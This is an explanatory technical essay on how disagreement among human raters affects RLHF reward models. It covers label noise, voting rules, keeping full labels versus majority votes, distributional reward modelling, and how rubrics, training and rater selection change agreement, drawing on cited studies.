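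Suppose a severe rater takes s points off every answer. When that rater compares answers A and B, whose quality is q_A and q_B, the difference between their scores is (q_A − s) − (q_B − s) = q_A − q_B. The severity cancels out, so it has no effect on a reward model trained on this rater's choices.

Differences in leniency don't cancel out if different raters scored the two answers. A developer who builds preference pairs from such scores may record answer A as better only because its rater was more lenient.

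Differences in severity also affect a reward model trained to predict absolute scores. Suppose strict raters score one point lower than lenient ones and handle 80% of the medical prompts but only 20% of the others. Medical answers will then score 0.6 points lower on average than equally good answers on other subjects, and the model will learn to score medical answers lower.

This does most harm when the developer compares scores across prompts. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot only on answers that score at least 4 will throw out too many medical ones. Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable because it mostly compares answers to the same prompt, and taking 0.6 points off all of them doesn't change which is best. But some prompts have both medical and non-medical answers. If a user asks why they are always tired, the reward model may mark down an answer about anaemia and favour one about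 going to bed earlier, and the chatbot may learn to avoid the medical explanation.

### Random flips

A rater who clicks the wrong button reverses a preference label. If this happens at random to a share ε of labels, and p is the share that would have favoured A without the mistakes, then:

Observed share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If raters flip 20% of labels, a 90% preference for response A appears in the data as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The Bradley-Terry model calculates the score gap between two responses as the log of the odds, so the gap falls from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A still scores higher as long as raters flip fewer than half of the labels.

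Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most when the preference is strong. Even if everyone prefers A, flipping 20% of the labels reduces A's observed share to 80%, so the gap can't exceed 1.39. Weak preferences keep a larger share of their gap but become harder to detect. The observed share's distance from an even split shrinks to 60% of its original size, so a developer would need about 2.8 times as many labels to detect a close preference equally reliably.

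*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses the same formula and says that preference datasets may contain more than 20% noisy labels. The formula treats every flipped label as a mistake, but some may be sincere minority preferences.

Experiments on real models broadly agree with the arithmetic. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. DeBERTa still chose the right response more than 61% of the time with 30% of labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. Its average score gap halved with about 16% of labels swapped, while Gemma-2-2B's halved at about 33%. The formula predicts halving by 25% at the latest, so it is only a rough guide to how trained models behave.

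In the same experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped (the two figures use different correlation coefficients). Labels swapped half the time contain no information about quality, so the model was ranking responses partly by length. Random mistakes may therefore make a reward model rely more on superficial features, even though the mistakes favour no particular kind of answer.

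Some subjects are also more sensitive to noise than others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is supposed to be clearly better. Randomly corrupting 25% of the labels reduced average accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy fell by 8 points on reasoning but only about 1 on safety. Under systematic shifts in the grades, average accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

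These results assume that every label is equally likely to flip. If raters skim long answers, they will mislabel those more often. Suppose they flip 60% of the labels for one kind of pair. A 90% preference then appears as 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%, and the model learns the wrong order. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates flips that depend on the item. It tests direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finds that accuracy drops sharply as the flip rate rises. It proposes estimating each label's chance of being flipped, which can depend on features such as length. This could be risky with real raters, because assigning a high flip probability to labels on long answers might also discount the labels of people who prefer short ones.

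### What a 60% vote can mean

Suppose 60% of labels favour answer B. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would be the same whether every rater was unsure and chose B six times out of ten, or 60% of raters always chose B and the other 40% never did. In the second case, the 60% choose B because they think a helpful answer should be ready to use, and the 40% reject it because they think a helpful answer should explain the law.

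Repeated labels from the same raters can show whether a 60/40 split comes from raters who are all unsure or from two settled camps. If every rater is unsure and gives the majority answer 60% of the time, a rater will repeat their own answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and two different raters will agree equally often. If there are two settled camps, two different raters will still agree about 52% of the time, but each rater will always repeat their own answer. The larger the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others, the more of the disagreement is stable. Researchers have to leave enough time between the two rounds of labelling, because raters who remember their first answer will look more settled than they are.

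*Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes a similar comparison for whole datasets. If raters disagree with one another but are each consistent with themselves, the likely explanation is that they have different perspectives, and the developer has to decide whose reading the rubric should adopt. If raters are also inconsistent with themselves, the items are probably ambiguous or difficult, and the developer should probably start by looking at them.

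Training the chatbot can turn a small reward gap between two answers into a near-certain choice. In the standard RLHF formula, the ideal chatbot's odds of writing B rather than A are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by nearly 60. If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained chatbot will choose B about 98% of the time. This is reasonable if the raters disagreed because they were unsure, since B is probably a little better. But if they disagreed because they belonged to two camps, the 40% of people who preferred A will almost never get the kind of answer they wanted.

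### Reward models as elections

A reward model trained on several people's choices combines them somehow, even if its developer never chose a method. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which method standard training implicitly uses. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model, including who the rater is and how that rater interprets the instructions.

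The standard reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose five raters judge three answers to a tenant with a broken boiler: a letter, an explanation, and a referral to a lawyer. Three raters rank them letter, explanation, referral. The other two rank them explanation, referral, letter. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the explanation wins by seven points to the letter's six, although most raters ranked the letter first.

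| | Against letter | Against explanation | Against referral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Referral | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The letter beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the explanation has the highest average share of votes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares scores the explanation about 0.3 points above the letter. Without the referral, the letter would have scored 0.41 points above the explanation. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included.

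Under Borda count, an option can beat every rival head to head and still lose, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats as a failure. In this example the result is defensible, because the explanation is nobody's last choice. But raters could manipulate the result. If the three who want the letter pretended to like the explanation least, its average would fall to 40% and the letter would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, though it probably matters more for users with a cause than for paid annotators who will never use the chatbot.

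Their main example concerns strength of preference. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions, and asks its users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else. Suppose including the information makes answers 1 point less useful to these users, who are 80% of the total, and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness then rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons go against including it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

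A model trained to predict usefulness scores would include the grant information, because it would learn the average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of those averages from comparisons alone. The reason is that if the low-income students gained 2 points each instead of 20, they would make the same choices, but the average score would be higher without the information.

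This argument assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's. That is easy to accept in the example, because going without a grant is plainly worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph. Comparing one rater's dislike of bullet points with another's dislike of long sentences is much harder. Asking for scores doesn't solve this, because raters use scales differently, and a rater who gives only 1s and 5s would have more influence than one who stays near the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

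Random error causes less trouble. They show that, under mild conditions, the learned order matches the order of average usefulness if hidden context adds noise with the same distribution to every answer. The problem arises when the amount or pattern of disagreement varies between answers, as it does when raters read a criterion in different ways.

### Early evidence that models learn raters' habits

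Researchers distinguished random from systematic disagreement long before anyone trained chatbots with reward models. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) disputed the common belief that a kappa of 0.8 guarantees good training data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, introduced errors into the labels, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

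When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than it appeared. It did not learn the random errors, so it was often right when the test label was wrong. When the simulated rater overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels overused it as well, so measured accuracy was too high. Accuracy could be overstated in this way even at a kappa above 0.8 if the items' features only weakly predicted the correct label.

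The same risk arises when developers test a reward model on labels from the same raters who labelled its training data. A model that has learned those raters' preference for long answers will score well on their other labels, whatever the rubric says about length.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking the items on which two raters disagree and checking whether the two raters' labels are associated. This can't work when raters choose between two responses, because whenever they disagree, one must have chosen the first response and the other the second. A developer could instead check whether one rater usually picked the longer response in those cases.

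Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found a related problem in real data. They trained BERT, a language model, on each of three datasets of language questions written by crowdworkers. Telling the model who wrote each question raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although for one dataset the gain could have been due to chance. In that dataset, BERT could also identify the five most productive writers quite reliably from their text.

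The model then had to answer questions by writers whose work it had not seen in training. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. The 23-point drop is imprecise because that test set had only about 45 questions, but accuracy fell for all five groups of writers. In the other two datasets, it fell for only about half of the groups. Adding some of a writer's questions to the training data raised accuracy on that writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points in two of the three datasets. This suggests that accuracy fell more because the writers' habits were unfamiliar than because their questions were difficult.

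These workers wrote the text, while most preference raters only choose between responses and so leave fewer clues about who they are. The recommendation to test models on data from different people still applies. If a reward model predicts new raters' choices much worse than those of the raters it was trained on, it has probably learned something about those raters as well as the rubric.

### Majority votes and complete labels

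The usual response to disagreement is to collect several labels per pair and keep the majority's choice. This works well for random mistakes. If randomly flipping 20% of labels reduces a 90% preference for the better answer to 74%, the majority of three independent raters will choose that answer 83% of the time.

Majority voting also removes stable minority preferences from the labels. If 60% of people prefer B, a majority of three raters will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it about 98% of the time. Adding raters therefore makes the labels look more certain, even though the share of people who prefer B hasn't changed.

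*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports this kind of overconfidence in models trained to distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones. The models were most overconfident on posts the annotators had disagreed on. The experiments used one dataset and one family of models, and the paper only hypothesizes that the finding extends to reward models. It also acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one annotator misread the post.

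A developer can instead keep every label. For the Bradley-Terry model, this is the same as training on the share of raters who preferred each response, so the 60% vote still produces a reward gap of 0.41. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five ways of handling divided ratings by how much each reduced a chatbot's toxicity relative to a control model.

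| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept all ratings | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Used the majority's choice | −0.158 |
| Picked one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Kept only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings provides more training data than the other methods, but that can't be the main reason it did best, because averaging did nearly as well with only one value per item. Discarding items that raters disagreed on did worst, perhaps because it leaves less training data and no difficult cases. This ranking is based on lower toxicity and might differ for helpfulness.

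Some developers remove unreliable raters before combining the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on ratings of how harmful chatbot responses were. With small groups of raters, removing the most inconsistent people raised the average harm rating and changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters' scores were therefore lower on average, not just noisier. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these people out with a questionnaire. Whether removing them improves the reward model remains an open question.

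Developers often don't say which of these methods they chose or why. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that projects differ widely in how they select raters, write instructions and combine judgments, and that their technical reports often give only some of the reasons for these choices, or none.

### A separate model for each rater

If a dataset records who gave each label, a model can learn each rater's habits. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. The first is a neural network that is mostly shared, with a separate final part to predict each rater's labels. This becomes unwieldy with thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few items. The second represents each rater as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that a single shared network combines with the item. Raters with similar habits get similar embeddings, so the model can learn about one from another.

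Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, these designs don't assume that each item has one true label. They also make explicit whose judgments decide the outcome. In jury learning, for example, a developer must choose the make-up of a jury, and the system predicts how its members would vote.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* applies the idea to individual users. The system infers a hidden variable for each user, and the reward for a response depends on that variable. This suits differences in taste, such as whether someone likes long answers. It would handle raters who misunderstood the rubric poorly, because the model would preserve each misunderstanding. Xu and Jurgens note that researchers have paid much less attention to disagreement caused by the items or the task than to disagreement caused by the raters.

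Groups of raters are much harder to find when the data doesn't identify the raters. In the election example, full rankings show a camp of three and a camp of two. If five strangers had each compared one pair, a developer would see what share preferred each option but not which choices came from the same camp. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that comparisons of three responses are necessary when preferences differ in ways the data doesn't record.

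*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids identifying raters by training a group of reward models. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, about 60% of the models should score it higher. Each new model trains on whatever the earlier ones failed to match. But the models don't necessarily correspond to real people. Suppose 60% of raters prefer letters to explanations and 60% prefer short answers to long ones. The shares alone don't show whether these are the same people, so a model could combine preferences that no single rater has together.

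### Predicting a spread of scores

The models that Zhang and colleagues found better at detecting divided pairs predicted a spread of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed this earlier, under the name distributional preference learning. If μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, their simpler version replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

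Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A 60% vote can now come from a small difference in average quality between two answers, or from a larger difference with a lot of disagreement.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Combining these labels without marking which kind each one is resembles using a team of raters who interpret "better" in two ways. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each model preferred the harmful response.

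| Training labels and method | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution, usual score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical distribution, usual score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
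| Both, categorical distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from a cautious score, taken from the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution. Without it, both versions that predicted a distribution preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. A response that is helpful by one reading and harmful by the other gets a low cautious score because somebody would object to it. This seems sensible for dangerous requests, but for a question about a boiler it might favour a bland answer that nobody dislikes over one that most people would find more useful.

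Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a weakness in the formula. Multiplying every μ and σ by ten changes neither the fraction nor the predictions, so comparisons alone can't determine the absolute size of the spread.

Their solution is to add two "anchor" labels for each response, one for whether it is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of being above 0 and a 50% chance of being above 1. Its average must be 1 because it is equally likely to be above or below 1. Its standard deviation must also be 1, because a normal variable has an 84% chance of being above the point one standard deviation below its average, and that point is 0 here.

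Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets with divided preferences, including MultiPref. With a small Llama model and MultiPref's labels, the standard model scored 71.7% on RewardBench when trained on the share of raters who preferred each response, and 75.9% when trained on the majority choice. Models that predicted a spread scored 73.2% without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. Models trained on majority choices were sometimes more accurate, but their probabilities were often less reliable.

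Much of the improvement may have come from the source of the anchors. The preference datasets had no suitable labels, so the researchers made the anchors from the scores of an existing reward model or an AI judge. The anchored models therefore had information about quality that the standard models lacked. The anchors also came from one score per response, so they contain no direct evidence of how much people disagree about each response. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%.

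The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots. Chatbots trained with scores from the anchored models improved steadily, while those trained with majority choices or an unanchored spread soon got worse. Choosing responses by a cautious score gave better results than using the average. But another reward model did the final grading, so these results don't show that people would have preferred the responses.

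Asking people for the anchor labels would fix the first problem, but differences in rater severity would affect the labels again. Whether a response is "good" is an absolute judgment, and a strict rater will put fewer responses above the threshold. To separate severity from quality, a developer would need to have raters label shared items or assign items to raters at random.

### When several answers are acceptable

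A comparison forces raters to choose one answer even if they would accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that this is a fault in the measurement. One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Both dates can be acceptable, but a system that keeps only the most popular answer will lose one of them.

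In one study, 20 Malaysian participants saw prompts about local issues such as language, religion and work, each with three AI answers, and could accept as many answers as they liked. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and an answer had majority support if at least two of them accepted it. For 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more answers had majority support, so keeping only the top answer would have discarded at least one other that most raters accepted.

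The finding is less surprising than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. On a stricter test, all three participants accepted at least two of the same answers in 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected from random acceptance. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had considered the answers. For example, some accepted a second answer about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

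The study's twenty participants can't represent Malaysia, and Chua and colleagues say they weren't meant to. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so participants from Sabah or Sarawak may not have judged the prompts about their own regions. The researchers think 79% is probably an underestimate for this reason, but they had no way to test that.

They also didn't train a reward model. A real one scores every answer, so it could rate both dates highly and one only slightly higher. The chatbot mostly stops giving the second answer later, when training pushes it towards whichever answer scores best. Still, a preference label doesn't show whether the losing answer was unacceptable or almost as good, so a developer who wants to know has to ask raters that too.

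## What makes raters more consistent, and what does it cost?

An organisation whose raters disagree can rewrite the rubric, train the raters, settle their disputes afterwards, or choose different raters. Each method reduces some kinds of difference but not others, and any of them can raise agreement without making the labels better. Whether to use them depends on what the labels are for.

### One reading or many

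*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) argues that dataset creators should choose explicitly between two approaches. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one belief written into the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own views, so the dataset works like an opinion survey. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

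The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines changes what a disagreement means. If two annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the organisation can correct both. Under descriptive guidelines, the disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to record. It may also be a mistake, but there is no correct label to check it against. Descriptive labels are also expensive if they are meant to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples.

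When a rubric asks for the "more helpful" answer but neither defines "helpful" nor asks for personal opinions, some raters guess what the organisation wants and others say what they like, and nobody can tell afterwards which raters did which.

To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

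| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who had the short definition agreed as little as those who gave their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. Röttger and colleagues think the annotators with the definition fell back on their own views. Many rubrics for chatbot answers are about as short as that definition.

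The detailed guidelines greatly reduced pattern differences on a subject where people's values differ, and the random assignment makes this result hard to explain any other way. But kappa doesn't measure whether the guidelines defined hate speech sensibly.

### More specific criteria

Laux and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement. They recruited 307 people online to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. Each annotator received one of three sets of instructions at random.

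| Instructions | Content | Accuracy | Images that gave trouble | Said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | No steps; a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm is allowed; ramps must be easy to use, safe and have a handrail | 85.6% | 14 | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps; a small doorstep or kerb is allowed if technically necessary; ramps must be easy to use and safe | 76.8% | 16 | 40% |
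| Standard | A wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help | 74.9% | 18 | 43% |

Accuracy was 10.7 percentage points higher under the rules than under the standard, an improvement of 14%. About half of the annotators could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. The bonus raised accuracy much less, from 78.2% to 80.1%. The paper reports this as a 3% increase, although these figures give 2.4%.

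The most accurate group had both the full rules and the bonus. Its accuracy was probably 86.7%, the figure given repeatedly in the paper's main text, although the abstract gives 87.5%. The bonus had a significant effect only under the full rules. Similarly, annotators who spent longer on each image were more accurate only under the full rules. This makes sense, because looking at an image for longer doesn't teach an annotator that a ramp needs a handrail.

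Annotators took 15% longer per image under the rules (2.95 seconds) than under the standard (2.56 seconds). Laux and colleagues still consider the rules a cheaper way to raise accuracy than the bonus, which added two thirds to the base pay, but they did not count the cost of writing the rules.

The main objection to the experiment is that a researcher had decided the correct labels by applying the full rules, so only one group of annotators had the criteria used to mark their answers. An annotator given the standard could reasonably call an entrance accessible if the photograph showed a gentle ramp without a handrail, and the study would count that as a mistake. The results fit this explanation. The rules helped most with entrances that were not barrier-free, where accuracy was 76% under the rules and 60% under the standard. The incomplete rules, which left out the handrail, hardly improved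 on the standard.

Laux and colleagues reply that annotators given the rules still made mistakes, that varied interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, and that the rules came from German building codes. The last point is the strongest, because the codes give the rules some authority outside the experiment, which a rubric for chatbot answers seldom has.

The study also can't show how much the rules improved agreement, since annotators can agree on a wrong label. Judging a doorstep by eye is very different from judging whether an answer is cruel, so the hate speech experiment is better evidence for text that involves values.

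*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test for reward models that judge answers about images. Three annotators compared the AI answers in each example. During pilots, some annotators marked answers down over details that no one could determine from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers therefore told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as a major error of vision, reasoning or knowledge.

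The share of answers whose correctness annotators judged unanimously rose from 61% to 75%, and agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 74% to 83%. For judgments about which answer was better, the share without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. These are large gains from a change of wording, but the researchers compared earlier rounds with later ones, not randomly assigned groups, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They also hired experts at $250 an hour, which few labelling projects could afford.

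The word "major" also has a drawback. Two annotators who used to disagree about whether a small mistake mattered will now both ignore it. That is fine when one answer is good and the other bad, but when both are good, small mistakes may be the only difference between them.

Revising a rubric also requires somebody to decide which reading is right. For *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well language models clarify scientific problems, the researchers agreed in advance on the scores for five practice cases. When their annotator's scores differed, they kept their own and reworded the rubric. This is a sensible way to make a rubric match what the researchers mean, but it gives the annotator no chance to show that the researchers were mistaken.

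### Examples and yes-or-no questions

An organisation can show raters answers that scored 4 instead of defining where a score of 4 ends. In *MedMeta* (2026), which tests summaries of medical research, annotators practised on examples that came with the correct scores, with the reasons highlighted. Such examples should reduce level differences, because they give all raters the same fixed points on the scale. Including answers that satisfy one criterion but fail another can also reduce pattern differences. In the Skywork project, adding similar labelled pairs as examples raised agreement with the original labels by 6 or 7 points, though language models took part in that labelling.

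Examples can build up over time, as precedents do in a court. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) had annotators discuss items they disagreed about in groups of two or three, and each group had to propose a guideline for later annotators before anyone could leave. The discussions added five guidelines to a task about toxic comments and six to one about word similarity. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. This record would show whether two people who disagreed had followed different guidelines or read the same one differently, but keeping it adds work to every item.

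Another approach is to split a broad question into several narrow ones. Instead of scoring the boiler answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, a rater could say whether each one states the law correctly and whether it includes a step the tenant can take today. The rater no longer has to decide where a 4 ends and a 5 begins, which removes one source of level differences. The rater also doesn't have to decide how much each quality counts, which removes one source of pattern differences. But a strict rater may still answer "no" more readily than a lenient one, and the developer still has to weigh the qualities when combining the judgments.

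The Safe RLHF results support asking about each quality separately, since annotators agreed more about helpfulness and about safety than about an overall preference. There is little direct evidence that people also agree more on yes-or-no questions. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled a model's responses on a five-level rubric. Merging the five levels into two gave a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.54 or 0.45 on the full rubric (the paper gives both figures). But the researchers merged the levels after the labelling was done, so this doesn't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

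Raters using a checklist will also consistently give an answer no credit for anything the list leaves out, such as a safety warning.

### Training and discussion

Raters often practise together before the main task. The two raters in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) separately scored the same ten responses on scales from 0 to 3. They then discussed any gap of two points or more and corrected habits such as scoring one quality too low. This should reduce differences in severity as well as the largest pattern differences. Ten responses are enough to notice a rater who is a full point harsher, but not one who is only slightly harsher. Slight differences were hard to measure in PACES even after 50 candidates.

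A single meeting may leave much of the disagreement unresolved. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators labelled 120 episodes in which an AI agent handled a customer's request. A joint meeting about the criteria raised their raw agreement from 65% to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.306, and the remaining disagreements went to adjudication.

Tests of training can easily make it look better than it is. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded the same items before and after a workshop to resolve their disagreements, so any improvement could come partly from remembering what the workshop decided. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, used a better check. After its annotators had refined a guideline over several pilots, two people who had not helped to develop it applied it to 30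 randomly chosen episodes. Their agreement was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism. Testing a guideline on outsiders matters because raters who train together can develop unwritten conventions, as each baseball league's umpires did with the strike zone.

Discussion is particularly good at correcting plain errors. If one rater notices that an answer gets the law wrong, the other will usually accept the correction. The effect of discussion is less clear when both readings are reasonable. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators who disagreed had to reach consensus by referring to the guidelines rather than their personal judgment. Serious disputes went to the teams managing the data and finally to the algorithm developers. This adjudication removes every sort of disagreement from the finished data, but a rater who never hears the ruling will keep reading the rubric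 the same way.

Annotators can also reach consensus through deference. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with managers and engineers. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up dictated the work, that layers of checking put annotators under great pressure, and that daily targets rose as soon as annotators met them. Most of these annotators labelled images and video, so the study doesn't show how people argue about chatbot answers. But an annotator in that position has little reason to hold out against a reviewer. An organisation could look for deference by keeping the labels people gave before each discussion and later having them label similar items privately. If they return to their old readings, the discussion changed their labels but didn't persuade them.

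Projects don't always report agreement at the most informative stage. For *Directed Social Regard*, Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) hired four temporary workers for eight weeks, at $15 an hour, to score the attitudes expressed in online posts. The workers and researchers refined the definitions in group sessions. Afterwards the researchers removed scores that didn't follow the instructions, reviewed outliers for possible removal, and reported an overall alpha of 0.87. That figure describes the cleaned data, and the annotators' agreement before cleaning was presumably lower.

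None of this does much to reduce occasion differences. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, or small portions of long ones, because tired people make more mistakes. For its later tests, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the pairs where someone had called one answer "much" better, because slighter preferences were less stable. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the close decisions. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of slips and passing moods, and of severity if the raters are a random mix, but every extra judgment costs money. Averaging also can't reconcile two readings of a rubric, and the result may be a score that nobody would defend.

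### Choosing raters who agree

An organisation can also raise agreement by choosing raters who already agree. Buyl and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected its labellers on four criteria, one of which was agreement with its own researchers. *RAVEL* (2026), a project on evaluating AI writing, hired 36 writing experts and then had the five who agreed most with the others re-check every annotation. The practice predates chatbots. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets in which people judge arguments, and found that consistency with experts was among the main reasons for choosing annotators. Three datasets excluded people who disagreed with their fellow annotators, and only five selected people for characteristics such as gender, politics or nationality.

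Suppose 60 of 100 applicants think a helpful answer must be ready to use, and 40 think it must explain the law. Two people who interpret "helpful" the same way agree on 90% of items, and two who interpret it differently agree on 60%. A random pair will then agree about 76% of the time. If the researchers favour explanations and hire only from the 40 applicants who share that view, agreement rises to 90%, even though nobody has become better at applying the rubric. The labels also no longer reflect the interpretation that most applicants held.

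This is ordinary quality control if the rubric is meant to express the researchers' reading. It is much harder to justify if the labels are supposed to show what people find helpful. Testing applicants only on clear cases would exclude careless applicants but fewer of those who read the rubric differently.

Selecting raters can unintentionally favour particular groups. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so researchers who share that tendency might reject applicants who don't. But such effects need checking in each case. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well annotators agreed with the combined labels in a sentiment dataset. Average agreement was 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and the differences were not statistically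 significant.

### Uniformity or discretion?

The first argument for uniformity is equal treatment. An asylum seeker's future shouldn't depend on which judge a clerk assigns, and binding guidelines brought American judges' sentences closer together. Arbitrary differences between raters can likewise affect users through the model. Written criteria also make somebody accountable. Röttger and colleagues observe that prescriptive guidelines let people see which belief the data contains and object to it. When raters use their own judgment, the data still contains beliefs, but they are spread over thousands of labels, where critics can't easily find them.

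Reward models also seem to learn better from consistent labels. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. If half of the labels favour letters and half favour explanations, a model can't predict both, so it may learn an accidental pattern in the formatting instead.

The best argument for discretion concerns the cases that a rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose a word limit gives the wrong result for 5% of answers. Raters who follow it perfectly will be wrong about all of them, and because they agree, nothing will alert the organisation. Suppose that raters using their own judgment are each wrong about 15% of answers, but make their mistakes independently. A majority of three will be wrong about 6%, and a majority of five about 3%. Extra raters can therefore correct individual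 mistakes but not a mistake in the rule. (Real raters share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.)

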